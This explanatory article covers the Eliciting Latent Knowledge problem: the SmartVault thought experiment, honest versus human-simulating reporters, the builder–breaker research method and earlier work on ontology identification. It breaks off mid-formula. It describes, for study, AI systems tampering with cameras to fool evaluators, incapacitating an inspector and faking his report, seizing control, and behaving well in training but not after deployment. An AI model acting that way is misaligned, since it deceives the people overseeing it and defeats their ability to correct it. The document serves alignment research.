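# Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as an example of conceptual technical AI safety research

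## What does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge ask?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when the people training it cannot check the answer. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they published as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021.

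"Latent knowledge" means information that a trained model uses to do its task but that its ordinary outputs may not reveal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu study it through arguments and thought experiments, without measuring any trained system. This makes ELK an example of conceptual research, which advances mainly by framing problems and reasoning about imagined cases rather than by data or formal proof.

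A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns inputs into outputs. A loss is a number that measures how badly those outputs do on the training examples. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, in which a program works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and an ordinary loss scores only outputs. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises because two models can therefore work quite differently inside and still have exactly the same loss.

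The other piece of background is the Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. A small one might run from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is gone" to "the camera shows an empty pedestal". Given the observed values of some variables, the net gives probabilities for the rest, though working back from effects to causes can take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets as a simple stand-in for how an AI or a human reasons about the world, though they don't expect any real model to be this tidy.

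### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room) that can work together in complicated ways to stop even sophisticated robberies. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators, so they build an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is a predictor. It uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. Human evaluators judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these sequences are simple enough for a human to follow, but many aren't. The design is attractive because nobody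 has to follow them, since the evaluators judge only the predicted footage.

They only see the outcome on camera, though. A plan that keeps the thief out ends with footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or leaves a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The search ranks plans by how the footage looks, so it doesn't favor the plan that keeps the thief out.

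Christiano and colleagues think the owners should take extra precautions but don't want to rely on them. These could include cameras that watch each other, more attentive evaluators, or a person who visits the vault and reports what they find. Such precautions may fail once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. The owners would also have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own security system. Another option is to refuse to build any AI that picks plans humans can't follow, but if such systems turn out to work very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

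ELK starts from the observation that the predictor may already contain the missing information. A plan might end with a thief hanging a screen in front of the camera and carrying the diamond away. From then on, the footage depends on the screen, not the pedestal. If a predictor forecasts this footage correctly by modeling what the thief will do, it must represent the screen somewhere in its computation. In the Bayes-net version, the probabilities that the net assigns to its variables must reflect the tampering.

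That argument depends heavily on the claim that the predictor gets the scene right because it represents the screen. A predictor that had only learned the habit of forecasting a diamond, since the camera nearly always shows one, would also get this scene right without representing the screen. Christiano and colleagues have informal criteria for knowledge that would exclude such a case. The inference is much safer when the footage depends on details of the trick that no habit would get right.

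The owners' question is also quite mundane. It concerns what is really in the room, not whether the AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do, and people understand what it means for a camera to show, or not show, what is really there. The owners don't need an explanation of how the trick worked. If they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan.

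### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor outputs video and can't answer questions in English. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output branch that shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. Developers train the reporter to answer questions in natural language from the predictor's internal state.

Nobody can supply reliable answers for the scenes that matter most, because those scenes fool people. The baseline strategy is to train the reporter on easy scenes and hope that it also answers honestly on hard ones. In the easy scenes, a weak AI operates the actuators, so humans can tell exactly what happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in extremely obvious ways. The reporter learns to match the human answers, and the developers hope it will keep answering honestly when a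 stronger AI takes over. This hope has some basis, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and translating that understanding into words may well be the most natural way to answer.

The trouble is that at least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training.

The desired reporter is the **direct translator**, which answers according to the predictor's model of what is happening. Suppose that the human and the predictor each reason with a different Bayes net. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates,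 and sets the human's variable accordingly. It sets every other human variable that the question involves by applying the appropriate function to the predictor's variables, and then reads off the answer.

The **human simulator** uses only the action sequence and the footage, including the predicted footage, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. It models how a human would reason from that evidence and reports what the human *would* conclude, whereas the direct translator reports what the human *should* believe.

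Suppose a human observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has stolen the diamond and left a flawless fake image, and that otherwise the diamond is safe. Both possibilities would look the same on camera, so seeing a diamond doesn't change the observer's odds, and the human simulator reports 99.9% confidence that the diamond is there. Unlike the observer, the predictor can follow the action sequence, and it might assign a 99% probability to the fake image. In that case, the direct translator would report that the diamond is almost certainly gone.

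The table below gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in four scenes. The baseline strategy trains on scenes like the first three.

| Scene | In training? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief at the door | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
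| The thief hangs a screen before the camera and takes the diamond; the screen rips on video | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief does the same, and the screen never rips | No | No | "No" | "Yes" |

On the training scenes, both reporters always match the human labels, so they have the same loss. They give different answers only on the last scene, which can't go into the training set with the right label because the person labelling it would believe that the diamond was still there. If such a scene were included and labelled "yes", the error would favour the human simulator, because training would penalise the direct translator for its correct answer.

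Christiano and colleagues claim only that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find, and they want either an argument that the baseline won't fail or a better strategy. If training produced the human simulator, the reporter would be useless for its purpose, because a search for plans that get good answers from it would again reward plans that fool people.

The same two possibilities arise for a chatbot. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it replies "Yes". An honest model would give the same reply, so the questioner can't tell from the answer which kind of model it is.

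### The formal statement

The general problem starts with what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark, the system that developers would train if they weren't worried about alignment. It consists of an architecture $M_\theta$ (a form of model, with parameters $\theta$), a loss $\mathcal{L}(M_\theta)$, and an optimisation algorithm that selects parameters $\theta^*$ to make the loss small. The task could be predicting video, predicting how humans label images, or acting in some environment for reward.

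To solve ELK for this benchmark, one has to supply two things:

- a modified architecture $M^+_\theta$, with the same inputs and outputs as $M_\theta$, except that after producing all its other outputs it can answer a question $Q$ in natural language;
- a modified training procedure for $M^+_\theta$ that uses a similar amount of computation. It might minimise a different loss from the start, or it might train the ordinary model first and fine-tune it afterwards.

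Write $\theta^+$ for the parameters that this procedure selects. The solution succeeds if the trained model $M^+_{\theta^+}$ meets three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as $M_{\theta^*}$.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same: $\mathcal{L}(M^+_{\theta^+}) \approx \mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*})$.
3. When someone asks it a question $Q$, it gives an answer $A$ that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

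The limits on training cost, running time and loss rule out solutions that would make an aligned AI uncompetitive. A developer could avoid hidden knowledge by training a predictor too weak to have any, or could perhaps get honest answers by spending a thousand times as much on training. Neither helps if a competitor can build an unaligned version for less and get more out of it. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to build the unaligned version.

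The third condition is central to the problem, but it is weaker than it may look because it compares the answer with what the model knows rather than with the truth. If a thief fools the predictor too, a reporter that wrongly says the diamond is safe still meets the condition. The word "unambiguously" weakens the condition further by limiting it to clear questions about things that already mean something to humans. ARC calls this narrow elicitation. The model doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years.

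The demand is very strong in another respect. ARC wants a worst-case solution, which is a training strategy that works however training shapes the model's inner workings. It tests candidates in a game where one side proposes a strategy and the other looks for a possible case in which it fails. The baseline fails this test. In the fourth scene of the table, the human simulator answers "yes", although the model has the information to tell that "no" is the better answer.

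The word "know" is the least formal part of the formal statement. Christiano and colleagues put it in quotation marks and don't define it. They doubt that anyone will have a formal definition before the problem is solved, but they think they can work without one for now because the model clearly knew better in the failures they have found so far.

The statement applies almost word for word to any system that was trained by gradient descent and has acquired knowledge that helps it achieve a low loss, even if no cameras or vaults are involved.

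### Where the idea came from

The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core of the difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It notes that this is close to "ontology identification", an older name for the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones when the two divide up the world differently. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, were interested in that task long before they themselves were.

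The earliest write-up they know of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI). An ontology, in this sense, is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model its environment. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. Then the agent replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are no longer fundamental, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The goal now refers to nothing, and the agent can't plan until somebody or something translates the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

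His proposed remedy is a map $\phi$ from the states of the new ontology $O_1$ to those of the old one $O_0$. If the old goal is a utility function $U$ (a rule that gives each state a number for how desirable it is), then $U \circ \phi$ is a goal for the new ontology that translates each state back and scores it as before. To find $\phi$, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly, and the two models should agree on what the sensors will show.

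He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that the corridor has five. The best of ten runs mapped the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the old corridor's two inner squares. Under this mapping, the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

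This case was easy in one important way, because the agent's sensors detect when it is at the right-hand end, so it can observe its goal state directly. In the SmartVault problem, the camera can't confirm the desired state. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it wasn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues believe that it would also fail on a counterexample much like the ones that defeat their own proposals.

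Diamond was already a stock example at MIRI. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seems precise. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia that hosted much of this work, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Even this goal loses its connection to the world if the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic and the AI later discovers nuclear physics.

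A close precursor of the human simulator appears in Yudkowsky's short article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, last edited in 2016. It describes an AI that must learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever they see a strawberry there. The trainers want the labels to point to the strawberry, but a chain of causes runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes and beliefs to the button. Concepts closer to the button fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, "strawberry" doesn't fit that label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" does. The AI's experiments don't help either, because if it makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the second person, they will press the button.

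Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially their own counterexample, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about which part of it to work on first. He is mostly concerned with errors in the labels, which give the wrong concept an outright advantage. They think there are promising ways to reduce or tolerate such errors, and worry more that training could produce the human simulator even if every label were correct.

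A related post, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers training a classifier on correctly labelled examples of tampering, such as scenes in which someone has put a television set in front of the sensor. The post argues that nobody can think of every such trick in advance, particularly if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth posed another precursor, the pointers problem, which is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's own model. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially equivalent to ontology identification.

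ARC says it mainly made the problem more precise and added a long list of possible approaches. The setting is also more specific, since ELK concerns a model trained by gradient descent, while much of the earlier work concerned an agent that revises its own picture of the world. The goal is more modest too, because ARC would be content with correct answers about cases as plain as a stolen diamond. Older discussions often focused on edge cases and called for a translation good enough to judge strange new situations.

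### What a solution was for

The purpose of studying the diamond example is to help align AI. Alignment researchers often split their problem into outer alignment, which is finding a reward signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, and inner alignment, which is making sure that the trained AI pursues the intended goal and doesn't merely behave well during training. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a worst-case solution to ELK would allow a full solution to outer alignment and some progress on inner alignment.

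They illustrate the hope with what they call a silly example. Suppose that the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI turns out to be having it bake cakes and scoring each cake for deliciousness from 1 to 10. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually becomes smart enough to launch a coup and force everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. The aim is to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired without training an AI that wants high cake scores. The plan has four steps:

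1. Search for instructions that would let a human with AI assistants bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may well be opaque, along the lines of "run this physics simulation". Use a solution to ELK to connect whatever the simulation contains to things that humans care about, such as whether people are alive.
3. Have the assisted human score predicted futures, using the simulation and this connection. The scoring should be cautious: keep humans safe, keep options open, and leave the large questions about what to aim for to future humans.
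4. Train a reward model on those scores, and use it to train a new AI, which they name Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

Narrow elicitation might be enough because the scoring in step 3 is cautious. The assisted human only has to ask the AI whether people are safe, fed and really there (rather than, say, moving pictures in front of a camera), not which futures are good. If even the questions about people are hard to answer for some future, something has already gone wrong with it.

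On this plan, a solution to ELK would be very valuable, but only if the other steps work as well. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge many potential problems in each of them. The search in step 1, for example, relies on imitative generalization, a technique they describe as very speculative. After looking at many of the more obvious ways their plan could fail, they judged that step 2 contains much of the difficulty. That judgment is an informed guess, and it is more a reason to start with ELK than evidence that the other steps would work.

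Step 4 can go wrong even with a perfect reward signal, because the new AI might behave well in training but catastrophically once deployed. This is the inner alignment problem. Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques that solve ELK to apply to it too, because both problems require a way to make training prefer an honest model to a different one with the same loss.

They also have an argument for ELK that doesn't depend on the cake example. They suggest that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to believe either that ELK will turn out to be easy in practice, perhaps because the baseline strategy works, or that humanity can get by with weaker AIs, whose work people can still check, until those AIs help to find something better. They had spoken to nobody who expected ELK to be a real problem but was content never to fix it. Never fixing it would mean letting AIs build a complicated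 factory in Tanzania with no way of finding out whether it makes drones designed to kill everyone.

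## How can a proposed solution be tested without running an experiment?

The AI models of 2021 were mostly too weak to show the problem that ELK describes, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu test training strategies on paper. Their method is a game between a builder, who proposes a strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a counterexample. A counterexample is a possible case, however unlikely, in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer even though the model knows the right one. They want the game to serve the purpose of proofs in theoretical fields and experiments in empirical ones.

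Christiano had described essentially the same method earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*, but with one researcher playing both parts, alternating between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He was looking for failures that involved "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejected any algorithm that would leave its users uncompetitive. The breaker's task is easier in the ELK version, because the breaker only has to find one bad answer.

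### A round with the baseline strategy

Each round has five steps. The baseline strategy goes through them as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, here to train the reporter on easy scenes and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
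3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, usually by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction. They can also argue that the strategy would produce the desired reporter after all.

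The breaker wins because the builder has little to say at step 5. Both reporters fit the training labels, and the builder can only guess that training will produce the direct translator.

If the breaker wins, the game returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the builder can often revise step 3 first, for example by borrowing an idea from the bad reporter. If the builder wins, the game returns to step 2 and the breaker tries another case. Christiano and colleagues hope to end up with either a strategy that seems to work on paper, which they could start testing in practice, or a test case where every strategy they can think of fails, which would make them doubt that ELK is possible.

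At step 2, the breaker only has to describe the details of the imagined world that affect whether the strategy works. In the baseline round, these are how the predictor works inside and how the humans who label the data arrive at their answers. The breaker can leave out everything else, such as who is president.

The breaker also can't use any function that fits the training data. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022 and say "banana" throughout 2022. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect realistic regularization (penalties or other measures that favour some models over others that fit the data equally well) to deal with them. The human simulator is a much better candidate because it follows a single coherent rule and the training labels came from humans.

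### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer isn't enough to win. The model might be wrong because it doesn't understand English, or because the thief fooled it too, and neither would be a failure to report what it knows. The breaker therefore has to argue for three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is sufficient if the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the words mean.
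- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that a human can easily understand, and that the case is a central example of it. The human may be unable to follow how the robbery happened, so long as they can understand that the diamond is gone.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

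The baseline can fail in all three ways at once when a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor very likely represents the swap, and if it can also predict how people would use the words "diamond" and "still in the room", it has the information needed to answer the owners' question. The human simulator would still answer "yes", no matter how simple the question was or how well the predictor modeled the scene.

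The third condition is much easier to meet on paper than in an experiment, because the breaker invents the predictor and can stipulate which variables it contains and what they represent. With a real network, researchers would have to discover this.

Christiano and colleagues look only for clear failures. They would therefore count a future strategy as a very promising step if its answers only ever led people to say "maybe that's a mistake, we're not sure".

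### Vague steps that could be made precise

Neither player normally writes out a full algorithm. The builder might start with an idea as loose as "only label the data we're confident about". Many strategies could be based on that idea, and the breaker first tries to defeat them all at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier by providing a more definite target.

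Either player must always be able to get more precise if needed. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. If a vague counterexample turns out to have no precise version, the researchers take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

*My research methodology* has a good example of this happening. Christiano was looking for a flaw in imitative generalization, a proposed technique that searches for a model of the world that a human can understand and can also use to predict the data, such as the next part of a video. His failure story went roughly like this:

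- The AI's best model describes the world in terms of something like atoms, and it predicts people's behaviour by simulating the atoms they are made of.
- The AI can read the video data directly off the simulated computer that stores it, so it never has to learn which atoms make up a person.
- A model that lets a human make the same predictions must contain the same facts about atoms. Any further facts about how atoms relate to people make the model more complicated, and so less probable at the outset, without improving its predictions.

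The search therefore favors leaving out the facts the human wanted. But when Christiano looked at the details, he found the story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself.

He then repaired the counterexample. The AI would have to reason more roughly about some parts of the world, but it could still do so in terms that were lower-level than human concepts, or just alien to them, and the same difficulty would come back. The repair was fair because the problem had never depended on the simulation being exact. He concluded that the failure could probably happen and returned to improving the technique. Asking for detail can thus expose a bad counterexample, though a counterexample that has been refuted once may still be repairable.

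The comparison with informal proofs is imperfect because a mathematician can write out a proof completely. Likewise, an algorithm designer who says "suppose the graph has two dense clusters joined by two edges" can list every point and edge. Christiano concedes that nobody can make a story about the world that precise, because too much is going on in it, and that traditional theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree. One can, for instance, specify exactly which formal language an imagined AI reasons in and the order in which it searches for proofs. His view seems right for the imagined model, which most counterexamples depend on, but less convincing for the claim that training would produce such a model.

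### Why one failure is enough

ARC wants a worst-case solution. If $S$ is the set of strategies and $W$ the set of possible cases, then the goal is to establish

$$\exists s \in S \;\; \forall w \in W : \; s \text{ yields an honest reporter in } w.$$

The breaker can reject a particular $s$ by finding just one $w$ in which it fails. The probability of $w$ doesn't matter, because the claim is that $s$ works in every case. If a developer claimed only that $s$ would *probably* work, one far-fetched case would hardly count against that claim.

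Accepting a strategy is much harder than rejecting one. The players can only check the cases they think of, so a strategy that survives every round may still fail in a case that nobody imagined. At best, Christiano expects some convincing arguments and several years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story, not a literal proof of safety. At that point he would implement the algorithm, and experiments might still reveal unanticipated failures.

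### The case for aiming at the worst case

Christiano and colleagues worry mainly that a method that works for AI at about human level might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop a new one. Methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people are obvious candidates, since they could fail very quickly once AI becomes superhuman in a few important areas. It may also be hard to study such failures, or to get a clear warning of them, until the danger is close. Fast AI progress would make all of these problems worse.

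These are reasons to care about failures that no current system exhibits, but they don't by themselves explain why an unlikely failure should rule out a strategy just as a likely one would.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris gives a better reason for assuming the worst case, using a comparison with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper could read every message between them. Usually nobody is reading the messages, but a method that works under this assumption also works in every easier situation, unlike one that depends on nobody listening. If no such method existed, cryptographers would learn that people had to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

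The worst case can also be easier to work on. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes much less effort than working out how it would behave in practice. The researcher can use very simple cases, since the algorithm has to work in those too. They also don't need to know what future AI will look like. A reply to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* calls the worst case the second-simplest assumption about the facts, after the assumption that the problem never comes up.

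Of these arguments, the one about timing depends most on a forecast, because developers will have time to repair their methods if AI improves slowly and the methods break down gradually. The argument from cryptography doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, but it requires that a worst-case solution exists. Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and said this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the method. He also thought a failed search would probably identify some simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable, which would be useful to know.

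### Is the Bayes net too simple?

The Bayes net is only a stand-in for how a model or a human reasons. Christiano and colleagues expect a real model to use a mixture of rough rules, correlations, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of, and humans don't reason with a single Bayes net either.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that a predictor could work by doing inference in a Bayes net, since this is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. A worst-case strategy must therefore handle this case, and the builder can't answer the breaker by calling it unrealistic. The report adds that a messy predictor would probably do something similar to inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time. It also reports similar counterexamples in the other simple test cases considered.

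This reply works well for rejecting strategies but doesn't help justify accepting one, because a strategy that handles Bayes nets might fail on a model that reasons in some other way. Christiano and colleagues would move on to messier cases after solving the simple ones, and they expect that later step to involve experiments eventually.

They also make the stronger claim that messiness won't make it any easier to train an honest reporter. Christiano argues in *My research methodology* that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. He had also never seen an alignment scheme that relied on complexity to work, though this is weak evidence because people had proposed so few schemes by 2021.

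Messiness could at least delay the failure. In a caricature by Christiano and colleagues, a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than $10^9$ parameters. The same method might keep working on a realistic AI with up to $10^{12}$ parameters, because most of those wouldn't belong to a single model that does the inference. The method would still fail in the worst case, but a factor of a thousand could matter a great deal to a developer deciding what to use next year.

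### What the standard throws away

The more serious objection is that a worst-case standard may discard methods that would work on the networks people actually train. ARC concedes on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models, but it accepts this because the approach lets it get through many ideas quickly.

Shlegeris's post explains where the drawback comes from. He distinguishes two situations that alignment researchers often confuse. In the first, something is optimising against you. If a misaligned AI chooses its actions to get past ten human reviewers, it doesn't help that only a tiny fraction of possible actions would fool them, because the AI is looking for that fraction. In the second, a process selects from a space that happens to contain bad things. Gradient descent isn't optimising for a dangerous model, so the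 risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might find. If half of them were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

Both situations occur in the SmartVault. The search for plans works like an adversary because it ranks plans by how good they look, and one plan that fools the reporter may be enough to lose the diamond. But the reporter is selected by gradient descent, which does not select for dishonesty as such. The breaker's description of the human simulator at step 4 shows that training could produce it, but not whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

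Christiano and colleagues answer that they don't want safety to depend on that number. This is a good reason to look for a better strategy, but not a reason to believe the baseline would fail in practice. They think a "best guess" approach to ELK today would use many of the ideas that fail in their own game.

The game isn't much help in choosing between such ideas. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Christiano said that the method was poorly suited to most practical questions about combining strategies, and that once he gave up on the worst case he would turn to messier reasoning backed by more evidence. He had already argued in *My research methodology* for doing theoretical and applied work in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that there would be no big theoretical insights and only empirical work would matter. So the objection largely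 stands, and a loss in the game is best read as meaning that a proposal lacks a guarantee.

### Who decides a round?

There is no formal rule for deciding who has won. Christiano and colleagues say that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", which they call unsatisfying.

Their defence is that the failures so far have been clear, which is hard to dispute for the baseline. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Christiano said he felt much better about using the group's definitions to judge a counterexample than about relying on them as formal definitions. He also allowed that precise definitions might be very useful for *solving* the problem, and that the existing counterexamples might have unrecognised flaws.

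Judging whether a case is plausible is harder than judging whether an answer is wrong. In a comment on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Shah liked the method, but later said that it required a fair amount of intuition and that he didn't think he could apply it himself. If a careful reader can't reproduce the judgments, the result of a round may depend on who is playing, especially when the players must judge what gradient descent would find easiest to learn.

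Christiano's best precedent is again cryptography. Its early researchers also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually reached definitions such as semantic security, which says roughly that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper with limited computing power no useful information about its contents. He acknowledges that this stage is usually short in theoretical computer science, where most work is on precisely defined problems. The precedent makes informal judging a reasonable way to start, but researchers working on ELK may not reach precise definitions as cryptographers did.

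## Why does better training data not settle the matter?

In the baseline strategy, every label is a human judgment about footage and actions, so the human simulator, a reporter that copies human judgment, fits the labels perfectly. The obvious fix is to add scenes that would fool an observer but where the trainers know what happened by other means. The human simulator would get these wrong and the direct translator would get them right, so the two would no longer have the same loss.

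Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect such labels. Each rules out the bad reporter from the previous round. But the first two still allow a better-informed bad reporter that fits the new labels, and humans may be unable to produce the labels the third requires.

### An operator who knows the trick

In the first strategy, a trusted human operates the vault's actuators and tries to fool other people watching, for example by tampering with the camera. The operator then labels the scene. Their label is better than an observer's because they chose the actions to produce a particular effect.

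Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer studies the footage and the actions, checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The human simulator copies the observer's reasoning, so it gives the wrong answer and training penalises it. An operator can know far more than an equally able observer can work out. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, an identical observer could take exponentially long to recover the text.

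This defeats the original human simulator, but not a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter still uses only human concepts, and it finds vulnerability 9. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage after an attack on vulnerability 9, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter with enough computation can presumably identify it too. If the predictor fails to identify it, the direct translator will also answer wrongly. The direct translator therefore no longer does better on any training scene, although the thorough reporter may need a lot of computation to do as well.

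The thorough reporter fails when the vault's AI uses knowledge that humans don't have. For example, a plan might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. A human operator could only have found this plan by accident, so the reporter is in effect simulating an operator who would be as surprised as the observer.

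Christiano and colleagues concede that such an accident isn't the most likely explanation of the scene. They still think a trained model could easily generalise this way, since it would never have seen anything so improbable in training. The most likely explanation might also be worse than an accident, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions.

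### AI assistants and the price of understanding

Humans who lack the concepts they need may be able to learn them. People already extend their understanding of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". Ordinary science may be too slow to keep up with a fast-learning AI, so the second strategy uses AI assistants to speed it up. An operator who has learned the new physics can use it in a plan and correctly label the result, which a reporter limited to the old human concepts will get wrong.

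The assistants could themselves be misaligned. Several proposals address this by breaking a hard task into smaller and smaller parts, until a human can judge the smallest ones directly:

- In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. Each can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only has to settle a narrow point.
- In iterated amplification, a human answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that work on parts of it. Developers then train a new assistant to match the combined answer, and repeat the process with the better assistant.
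- In recursive reward modeling, trained assistants help people evaluate the work of more capable systems.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these proposals have many potential problems and that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. They assume for the sake of argument that everything works and that the assistants describe what they discover as honestly as they can. Christiano had spent time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even under these assumptions.

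The remaining difficulty is the effort this takes. The predictor learned what it knows by gradient descent, while the assistants extend human knowledge in steps that people can follow. There's no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might well take much more effort to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold.

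A solution to ELK must use only a little more computation than training the unaligned model. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation needed for the model itself. Suppose, for illustration, that training the unaligned SmartVault AI takes 100 units of computation and the trainers can use another 10. If teaching people everything the AI knows through assisted science would take 1,000 units, the trainers have to stop far short of that.

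The new bad reporter does its best inference in the best human-understandable Bayes net the budget allows. As far as the trainers and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails if the AI later tampers with the sensors through a mechanism that net doesn't include.

This counterexample depends heavily on the limit on cost. Someone who expects competitors to build the cheaper, unaligned system should worry about it much more than a developer who can afford to spend ten times as much. It also describes only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues allow that there may be a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample, but they don't see how to make that argument.

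### Searching for a model that humans could adopt

The third strategy, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to search efficiently for improvements to the human's model of the world.

Let $z$ be a proposed change, such as a new theory or a large set of instructions. Let $x_i$ be the situations in the training data and $y_i$ what happened in them. In simplified form, the search looks for

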